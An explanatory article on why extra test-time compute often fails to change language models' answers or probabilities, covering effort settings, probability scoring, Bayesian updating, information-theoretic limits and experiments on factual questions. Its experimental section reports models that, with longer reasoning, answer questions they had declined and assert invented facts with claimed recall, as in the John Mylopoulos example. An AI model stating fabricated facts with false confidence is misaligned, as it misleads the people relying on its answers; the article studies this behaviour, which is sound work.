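# Diminishing returns from test-time compute when the prior or the context already decides the answer

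## Test-time compute and the probabilities that language models give

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after training. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can answer the same question many times and combine the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also includes searching over partial solutions and checking candidate answers. The extra computation has helped considerably on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but on many other questions it barely changes the probability that the model gives. The prior, meaning the probability before a particular piece of evidence or reasoning is considered, may already be strong enough to decide the answer, or a document in the prompt may decide it alone. A needed fact may also be in neither the model nor the prompt, in which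 case more reasoning will not supply it.

### Tokens, reasoning models and effort settings

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that an English token is roughly four characters long and that 100 tokens make about 75 words. To write each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Each new token requires another pass through the network, which is why researchers count compute in tokens.

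A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, in what are called reasoning tokens, before its final answer. Users of commercial models pay for these tokens but usually do not see the raw text. OpenAI tells developers that one answer may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them.

Providers offer a control over this length, called effort, thinking level or thinking budget. FutureSearch, an AI research company, sorts these controls into caps on the number of reasoning tokens and settings such as "low" or "high" that leave the exact number to the model. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro took a budget of up to 32,768 tokens, and Gemini 3 replaced the budget with named levels. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude models still reason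 about difficult problems, but less than at high effort.

### One longer chain or many samples

A user can spend more compute on a question through depth or repeated sampling. Depth means a single longer chain, in which each step can build on the earlier ones and the model can revisit mistakes. Repeated sampling means asking the same model the same question several times, with no attempt having access to the others, and combining the answers. The simplest way to combine them is a plurality vote, often called self-consistency, which returns the most frequent answer. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, recommend the longer chain where a solution can improve step by step, and repeated sampling where the model can produce different complete answers for the system to compare.

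*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens from sequential tokens. Total tokens measure compute. Sequential tokens are the length of the longest single chain, which sets the shortest possible waiting time. Sixteen samples of 2,000 tokens use as many total tokens as one chain of 32,000, but they can run in parallel, so their sequential count is 2,000 instead of 32,000.

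In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with eight open models, the models wrote more on harder problems without being told to. When results from different problems are pooled, long chains will therefore tend to go with wrong answers simply because hard problems produce both. Testing whether more reasoning helps requires comparing short and long chains on the same problem, and Agarwal and colleagues compared lengths only on problems for which they had both.

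### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples with written-out intermediate steps before a question, and the large models of the time imitated the steps. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On problems that needed a single arithmetic step, it barely helped and sometimes lowered the score slightly.

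In one of their controls, the models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation that the problem required, instead of reasoning. The dots did about as well as no reasoning, so the gains came from the intermediate results that the models wrote rather than from the extra tokens themselves. In the same year, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported gains from sampling up to 40 chains and returning the most frequent answer.

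OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to produce long reasoning without being asked for it in the prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, against test-time compute on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rose steadily. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC reasoning tests, described the chart as showing linear gains in accuracy for exponentially increasing compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample each, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same 64-sample vote raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

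OpenAI has since deprecated o1. In late-2026 models, the effort setting controls the trade-off between test-time compute and capability. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 that the "high" setting already gives most of the gain in capability and that gains above it are uneven.

### Three ways to read a probability from a model

Most of those figures are accuracies. To see whether more compute changes a model's degree of belief, researchers need a probability, which they can get in three ways.

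The obvious way is to ask. The model writes a number, say 0.85, and that is its stated probability, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The number is text like any other, and the model draws it digit by digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that keeping only the drawn digit throws away the probabilities of the digits that the model could have drawn instead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a way to recover them. One stops the model after "0.", reads off the probability P(d) of each of the ten digits, and averages:

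$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

Adding 0.05 places each first decimal digit in the middle of its range, so an 8 stands for 0.85. If the model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.86. About 20% of single runs would start with 0.7 and 30% with 0.9. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a model's stated confidence in two runs over the same question-answer pairs, so a shift of a few points between two effort settings may be only noise between runs.

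The second reading is the sampled probability, the share of samples that give a particular answer. If 14 of 20 samples return "yes", it is 0.70. Its standard error is about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10, so 20 samples are too few to reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.75.

Token probability is the probability that the model computed for the tokens of its answer, so measuring it requires neither asking the model for a number nor running it repeatedly. A one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, has a single probability. For longer answers, one can multiply the token probabilities together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take their geometric mean instead, so that a long answer does not score low merely because it is long.

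Reasoning drives these readings apart. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) writes the token probability of an answer as conditional on both the question x and the reasoning r that the model has just produced. The chance that the model gives answer a at all is an average over every chain of reasoning that it might have written:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

The share of samples that give answer a estimates P(a | x). The token probability at the end of one chain is P(a | x, r) for that chain alone, and once a chain has concluded B, B is nearly certain to be the next token. Suppose 70% of chains conclude B and 30% conclude C, and each ends with a token probability of 0.99 for its own conclusion. The sampled probability of B is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, while the token probability is 0.99 for whichever answer the chain reached. If asked to state its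 confidence as a number, the same model might write 0.85.

Sampled and token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write an answer, while a stated probability is the model's estimate of whether the answer is true. A model may write "UK" half the time and "United Kingdom" the other half without any doubt about which country is meant.

Kim and Kang measured how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They used five open models and four question-answering datasets, and kept each answer and its stated probability fixed while changing only that text. The mean token probability was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. Token probabilities were underconfident after the bare question in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, and overconfident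 after the original prompt in all 20. In 8 pairings, changing the context reversed whether the stated or the token probability was better calibrated. These were small models answering without a reasoning phase, though the shift reappeared in four larger ones.

That result makes any general ranking of the methods doubtful. A review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence, but Kim and Kang list earlier comparisons that came out both ways. Experiments on longer reasoning should use the same method throughout, because a change of method can be mistaken for an effect of the reasoning.

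### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier}=(p-o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who gives 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. One forecaster can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse Brier score, as in the case of two forecasters who answer the same three questions.

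| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's Brier score | Forecaster B | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on Monday? | 1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| Will the train be late? | 0 | 0.6 | 0.360 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| Will the shop be shut? | 0 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.137 | 0.33 | 0.222 |

B gives every event a probability of one third, and one event in three happens, so B is perfectly calibrated. A's probabilities average more than one half, which is too high, but A still has the better Brier score because it gave its high probability to the event that happened. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

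Three questions are far too few to judge calibration. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort hundreds of answers into bins by probability and average the gap between probability and accuracy across the bins. When they only care how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, they use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

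For the forecasts in the table, if longer reasoning moves A from 0.9 to 0.95 on the rain, A's average score improves by 0.0025. If it moves A from 0.6 to 0.3 on the train, the average improves by 0.09, which is 36 times as much. When a probability is already close to the correct value of 0 or 1, further reasoning can barely improve the score, however much compute the model uses.

### Stored knowledge and evidence in the prompt

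A model's answer depends on its parameters and its prompt. The parameters are the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and they store whatever the model retains about the world. As Niu and colleagues define it, using test-time compute leaves the parameters unchanged. The prompt contains the question and any accompanying material, such as a document, worked examples or search results. Contextual evidence is the part of the prompt that bears on the answer, and it changes with every request.

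A model generates reasoning tokens from its parameters and the prompt. These tokens can look like a further source of information because they become part of the model's input. They can make explicit a consequence that was only implicit before, but they cannot bring in a fact from outside. A web search can, which is why Niu and colleagues treat it separately from longer reasoning and sampling. They write that more internal computation cannot by itself supply evidence that is unavailable.

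Suppose someone attaches the lease of their flat and asks how many months' notice they have to give. Clause 14 contains the words "two months". Once the model has read the clause, it gives nearly all the probability to "two". It would do the same on the hundredth sample or after 20,000 reasoning tokens, because it could only use those tokens to read clause 14 again. Claude models often skip this reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question might get a direct answer, while a multistep mathematics problem triggers more reasoning.

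Now the same person asks for the proof of a difficult theorem. The prompt contains the definitions and the model's parameters encode the standard results, so no fact is missing, but the proof itself may not be written down anywhere. The model has to try an approach and, when it fails, start again from the one lemma that still holds. With 20,000 tokens to do this, it might produce a proof instead of a guess.

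## How prior odds and evidence fix a probability

Reading one clause of a lease can settle a tenant's question, while proving a theorem may take many attempts. How far a probability can still move depends on the information it already reflects. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 90% is odds of 9, and 10% is odds of 1/9.

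Evidence E multiplies the odds of a claim H by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose the tenant also asks whether the lease allows a dog. Few leases do, so before reading the lease, the model gives this a 10% probability. It then finds a clause that permits dogs, which is 1,000 times more likely to appear in a lease that allows them than in one that does not. The odds go from 1/9 to 1000/9, or about 111, and the probability rises to about 99.1%. If the landlord's advertisement also called the building pet-friendly, a description three times more likely if the lease allows dogs, the odds would triple to 333 and the probability would reach 99.7%. The same advertisement would have raised a probability of 50%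 to 75%.

### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Alan Turing used the method for wartime codebreaking in 1941. He measured weights in bans, using logarithms to base 10, and in decibans, which are tenths of a ban. Good thought that a deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, was about the smallest weight people could perceive.

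In decibans, the lease starts at −9.5, the clause adds 30 and the advertisement adds 4.8. The advertisement adds the same amount whatever the starting probability, but it changes the probability less near 0 or 1. A small weight w, measured in natural logarithms, changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) × w. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, the same weak evidence moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as one of 99%.

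Weights add only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and each other result multiplies them by 4/5. The throws are independent once we know which die it is, so the factors can be multiplied in any order. A chain of reasoning that quotes the dog clause ten times still contains one piece of evidence. If the model counted the clause even twice, it would arrive at odds of about 111,000 without any new evidence.

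### A strong prior and weak evidence

A strong prior can make a probability just as hard to move. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the prompt contains a forum post naming Sydney. If such a post would be five times as likely if Sydney were the capital, the odds for Canberra fall from 999 to about 200, and the probability falls from 99.9% to 99.5%. Five independent posts of that kind would bring it down to 24%, but five copies of one post would have no more effect than the original.

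In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A reader who expects every new argument to shift an estimate noticeably may therefore think a model is faulty when it is behaving correctly.

No finite likelihood ratio can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1, because the corresponding odds are zero or infinite. Cromwell's law, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice to reserve priors of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true.

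### What thinking can and cannot change

The dog clause and the forum post are observations, but a model makes no new observations by reasoning for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between observing and reasoning with a computer whose output one cannot predict. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, "no amount of thinking in isolation" will reveal it. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, a person with enough patience can work it out.

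Standard probability theory does not allow for the second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, and an ideal Bayesian would be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, so it would gain nothing from test-time compute. Language models and people have not, so thinking can help them. Garrabrant and colleagues regard 10% as the sensible probability of a 7 until someone calculates the digit.

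Reasoning can also help a model recall a fact that it has stored but did not retrieve at once. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning helps models answer simple questions about a single fact, even though these questions require no deduction. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026), frontier models can recall 10–20% of facts only by thinking. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain from thinking was 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which leave less to recover.

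The third use of thinking is to correct slips, such as a dropped minus sign or a clause about the tenant that the model read as being about the landlord. Finding a slip can change the odds as much as an outside observation would. A model that finds a contradiction in its argument has good reason to lower its confidence, but it still cannot find out by thinking how the coin landed.

### Why one cannot expect to become more confident

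Before thinking further, a reasoner can ask what probability it expects to have afterwards. If its beliefs are coherent, the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, equals its present probability. This is the martingale property, after the mathematical term for a fair game. With p for the present probability and Q for the later one, it reads

$$E[Q]=p$$

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that a coin is fair and that its chance of heads is unknown. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 0.84. A sixth head, which has probability 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a tail, which has probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The average is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84, so the likely small rise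 exactly offsets the unlikely large fall. The analyst can expect to learn something from the toss, but not to become more confident in the second hypothesis on average. An analyst who expected to become more confident should already have raised the estimate.

That argument concerns a future observation. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms extends it to a person who is "just going to think". The person must trust their later belief, meaning that if they learned they would later give a claim a probability of 0.8, they would give it 0.8 now. In Skyrms's example of where this fails, a captor is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain, which will make the prisoner believe the opposite of what an experiment shows. The prisoner should not adopt those beliefs in advance.

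Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this property for reasoners that improve their probabilities by calculating. Over time, their algorithm's current probability comes to approximately equal what it expects its future probability to be. The result holds only in the limit and the algorithm is impractical, so it is a standard for good reasoning and doesn't describe how language models behave. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) makes a similar reservation about medical risk scores, which only estimate the true conditional probabilities. Language models do depart from the property. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) could predict the direction of the models' updates from their first opinions.

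### The most that further thinking can be worth

The martingale property puts a ceiling on how much longer reasoning can improve a probability. Suppose that the present estimate p and the later estimate Q are both calibrated, so that a claim is true with probability Q whenever the later estimate is Q. The expected Brier score of the present estimate is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

because the claim is true with probability p, which costs (1 − p)², and false with probability 1 − p, which costs p². By the same calculation the later estimate has an expected score of E[Q(1 − Q)]. Since E[Q] = p, the expected improvement is

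$$p(1-p)-E[Q(1-Q)]=E[Q^2]-p^2=\operatorname{Var}(Q)$$

The expected gain is therefore the variance of the later probability Q, which measures how far thinking is likely to move it. Q lies between 0 and 1, so Q² is never larger than Q and E[Q²] is at most p. The variance, E[Q²] − p², is therefore at most p(1 − p), with equality only when thinking always leads to a certain and correct conclusion.

If an hour of thought is equally likely to move an estimate of 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8, the expected gain is 0.01. In the coin example, the expected gain is about 0.014 and the ceiling is 0.133. The table gives the ceiling at several starting probabilities, along with the effect of one more consideration with a likelihood ratio of 3.

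| Present probability | After a likelihood ratio of 3 | Largest expected Brier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.2500 |
| 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.2100 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.0900 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.0010 |

The ceiling is an average over many questions. A reasoner that gives 0.99 to a wrong answer could save 0.98 on that question by finding the error. But if its estimates are calibrated, only one such answer in a hundred is wrong, and the estimates don't show which one.

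*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the textbook result that any spread of later beliefs that averages to the prior can come from some piece of evidence. The ceiling can therefore be reached in principle, though reaching it may take an observation. For the unseen coin toss, the ceiling is 0.25 and the gain from thinking alone is zero.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that when a person rationally updates a probability p over many steps, the expected sum of its squared changes equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). If the person eventually learns the answer, the expected sum equals the starting value of p(1 − p). For example, the probability of getting two heads in two fair coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0%, a squared change of 1/16. If the first toss is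 heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%, so the squared changes add up to 5/16. The average is 3/16, or 0.25 × 0.75.

This allows a test of reasoning that keeps changing direction. Each swing between 0.2 and 0.8 adds 0.36 to the total movement. A rational reasoner who starts at 0.5 expects a total of at most 0.25 and has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5, which is about 14 such swings. Augenblick and Rabin found that human forecasters of geopolitical events moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Researchers have since applied the test to language-model agents, for example in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026).

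The size of the ceiling depends on the score. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that each valid measure of uncertainty has a matching measure of information, and that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, the ceiling is the entropy of the estimate. This is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.056 at p = 0.99, a ratio of about 12, compared with 25 under the Brier score. Improving a probability that is already near 1 is therefore worth relatively more under the logarithmic score.

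### Confident estimates that are wrong

All this assumes that the first estimate is calibrated. Suppose instead that a model writes 0.99 on a large set of questions and is right on only 80% of them. Its average Brier score on those questions is

$$0.8\times 0.01^2+0.2\times 0.99^2\approx 0.196$$

so perfect reasoning could gain up to 0.196 per question, about 20 times the 0.0099 that the model's own number implies. Part of that needs no reasoning at all, since replacing every 0.99 with 0.80 would recover 0.036.

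An estimate can also be too confident because it rests on a misreading. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the point about calculations of catastrophic risk. An expert's figure is the probability of an event X on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. If s is the chance that it is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X)=s\times P(X\mid \text{sound})+(1-s)\times P(X\mid \text{flawed})$$

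A report may put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand a reasonable chance of a mistake in a simple calculation, partly because hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. Allowing for a flawed argument changes an estimate greatly only when the probability is extreme, and it lowers very high probabilities.

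It also weakens decisive evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model misread the dog clause and would have seen a permission whatever the lease said. If the lease forbids dogs, the chance of seeing a permission is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 91. The probability that the tenant may keep a dog falls from 99.1% to 91%, and the ceiling on the value of more thinking rises about ninefold, from 0.009 to 0.082.

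In this case, rereading the clause is a good use of the first few hundred tokens. If the second reading agrees with the first, and their mistakes are independent, the probability returns to about 99.0%. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second, independent argument for the same reason, because two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one is. Further deductions from the first reading would not help, since they would inherit any mistake in it.

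### Three reasons why a probability stays flat

When a model gives the same probability after 500 reasoning tokens and after 20,000, the evidence may have been decisive. In that case the probability is rightly close to 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is near zero and more reasoning can gain almost nothing. Strong enough contrary evidence could still overturn the conclusion. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 against the dog being allowed would lower the probability only from 99.1% to 97.4%, but a later amendment banning all animals could reverse it.

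The remaining uncertainty may instead come from a fact about the world that the model can't derive or recall, as with the unseen coin. The estimate can then be 0.5, or 0.7 for an election, where p(1 − p) is large, but more thinking doesn't change it. Looking at the coin would settle the question.

The reasoner may instead be stuck at a probability that the prompt and its own knowledge don't support, because it keeps a misreading, never tries the step that would work, or argues only for its first opinion. He et al. call a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing opinion "belief entrenchment". A model can be stuck at any probability, including 0.99, where its answers look the same as those of a model with decisive evidence.

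Tests of the martingale property cannot always distinguish these cases. A belief that never changes satisfies E[Q] = p whether or not it is right, and Augenblick and Rabin show that one sequence of very small changes is never enough to prove a reasoner irrational. Checking the answers can distinguish them, because a stuck model's confident answers will be wrong more often than its probabilities imply, while a model that gives 0.5 to unseen coin tosses will be right about half the time. Where the answers are unknown, a researcher can add evidence of known strength to the prompt and check whether the odds change by the right factor.

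## The limit set by what the model and the prompt contain

A fact that was missing from a model's training data, or too rare there for the model to retain, is like the unseen coin. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) prove that computation alone cannot supply such a fact. The proof covers every method that only runs a fixed model, including one long chain of reasoning and a vote over many chains. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and found that longer reasoning seldom made them more accurate.

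### Arbitrary facts and mutual information

The proof starts from what Zhao and colleagues call arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, which nobody could infer from general patterns. Each question has a finite set of candidate answers, all equally likely to be correct. The answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another, so memorising a million other birthdays would not improve the chance of getting this one right.

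Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is log m for m equally likely answers. A birthday equally likely to fall on any of 365 days has an entropy of log 365, or about 5.90 in natural logarithms. Learning the month leaves about 30 days and an entropy of about 3.42, so the month carries about 2.48 units of information about the birthday, while the person's shoe size carries none.

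A trained model can also carry information about a birthday. Its mutual information with the birthday is how much someone could learn about the date by examining every parameter of the model. This is 5.90 if the model has stored the date and zero if the training data contained nothing about it.

### Why more computation adds no information

Zhao and colleagues describe compute-only scaling as a procedure that sends the model a query, receives a response, and chooses the next query based on everything so far. After k rounds, it turns the transcript into a final answer. Long reasoning, voting, and asking the model to check its own work all fit this description. The procedure may read the model's token probabilities, but it may not search the web or change the parameters.

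Let A be the correct answer, p̂ the trained model, T the transcript, R the final answer and c the prompt. The birthday influences the training text and so the model, the model generates the transcript, and the final answer comes from the transcript. Each stage depends on the birthday only through the stage before it. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that information about the starting point can never grow along such a chain:

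$$I(A;R\mid c)\le I(A;T\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

To prove that the inequality applies, Zhao and colleagues split the transcript into its steps. The procedure picks each query based on the transcript so far, and the model draws each response from its own probabilities. Neither step depends on the true date, so for a given model, any transcript is as likely if the birthday is 3 May as if it is 9 October. The number of rounds does not appear in the last term, so the ceiling is the same for any number of rounds.

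The inequality holds for a fixed prompt, and evidence in the prompt changes the initial uncertainty about the answer. Once the lease is in the prompt, the entropy of its notice period is close to zero, and a model can answer correctly without having stored anything about that lease. A prior that strongly favors one answer has the same effect, because guessing that answer is usually right. A search tool raises the limit to the information in the model and the tool together, which is also why search matters in forecasting.

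### The bound for a birthday

Fano's inequality converts the ceiling on information into a floor under the error rate. With m equally likely answers, and I for the information that the model has about the correct one,

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, the information is zero and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 1 − 0.693/5.900, or about 88%. This bound is valid but loose, since a blind guess is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time.

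The floor on the error rate is loose mostly because of the log 2 term. Fano's argument splits the uncertainty left after the final answer into uncertainty about whether that answer is right and, if it is wrong, about which candidate is correct. Zhao and colleagues replace the first with its largest possible value, log 2, which it reaches only at an error rate of 50%. Using the exact value raises the floor to about 99.3%. If the model's answer must also be a date, only 364 candidates remain when it is wrong, and the floor becomes exactly 364/365, or about 99.7%.

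The simple version gets looser when the model has partial information or when there are few options.

| Question | Information in the model | Lowest error rate the bound allows | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit serial number | None | 95% | 99.9999% |
| Birthday | None | 88% | 99.7% |
| Birthday | The month | 46% | 96.7% |
| Unseen coin toss | None | 0% | 50% |

For a yes-or-no question the bound is empty, though the data-processing inequality still holds.

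A model can also decline to answer, which Zhao and colleagues count as neither right nor wrong. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination. Because the bound caps the share of correct answers, a model that answers more often must eventually be wrong more often. For questions about unseen birthdays, the cap is about 12%. A model that answers every question is therefore wrong on at least about 88% of them, and one that answers half is wrong on at least about 38% of all the questions. The theorem doesn't determine whether longer reasoning makes a model answer more often.

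### Fourteen models on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues measured this on three sets of questions, without search. SimpleQA asks for single obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into search engines. FRAMES requires several steps, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The researchers varied the effort setting or thinking budget where a model had one. For the smaller open models, they added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most models to answer only when sure.

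Accuracy stayed mostly flat as test-time compute increased. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two percentage points from nearly three times the tokens. Voting over 15 samples instead of taking one did not change o3-mini's accuracy.

Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5 as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. For GPT-5 mini it rose by more than 15 points. Most of the increase came from models answering questions they had declined with less reasoning. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort.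 Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, and it declined 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions that it stopped getting wrong.

In one example, a refusal at low reasoning effort became an error at high effort. The model gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, it considered 2011 and 2012, then answered that it did not know. At high effort, it proposed 2005, wrote several times that it recalled seeing his name in that year's list, and gave 2005 as its answer. The correct year is 1993. Zhao and colleagues interpret such traces as confirmation bias.

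They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the SimpleQA traces at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The model spent a larger part of its reasoning after proposing the answer, but the figures do not show that it settled on it sooner.

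Some models did gain from more reasoning. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b improved by 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort, which used more than twice as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budgets grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048.

The small budgets had ended Gemini's reasoning too early. One question asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the prime ministers' dates stored, but with 256 tokens it got only as far as the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens it went on to 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

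### The same questions with and without search

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited when the model has little or no information about the answer, so more computation cannot help much, and compute-limited when the model has enough information but has not yet extracted or combined it. The Diana question was compute-limited at 256 tokens, while a question about a birthday the model has never seen is information-limited at any token budget.

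When a model lacks the facts to answer a question, access to a source can make extra compute useful. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. A typical question describes a film by an article about it, and describes the article's author as sharing a name with someone who won an architecture medal. With a search tool, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as the model used more compute, and the share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

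This is the clearest experiment in the paper because the model and the questions are the same in both conditions. However, a model with a search tool and more compute can run more searches as well as reason longer about what it finds, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from new documents rather than longer reasoning. Supplying the same documents at every effort setting would isolate the effect of reasoning.

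### How close models come to the limit

The theorem limits every method but does not measure how close a given model is to the limit. A model may fail to recall a fact it has stored, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* tests storage and recall separately. To test storage, the experimenters show the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and ask it to complete the sentence without reasoning. To test recall, they ask ordinary questions in several phrasings and in both directions.

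GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with it. For a stored fact the mutual information is high, so Fano's inequality would permit an error rate near zero. The bound therefore does not account for most of the errors that remained with thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. This is what one would expect if thinking mostly retrieves information and seldom creates any.

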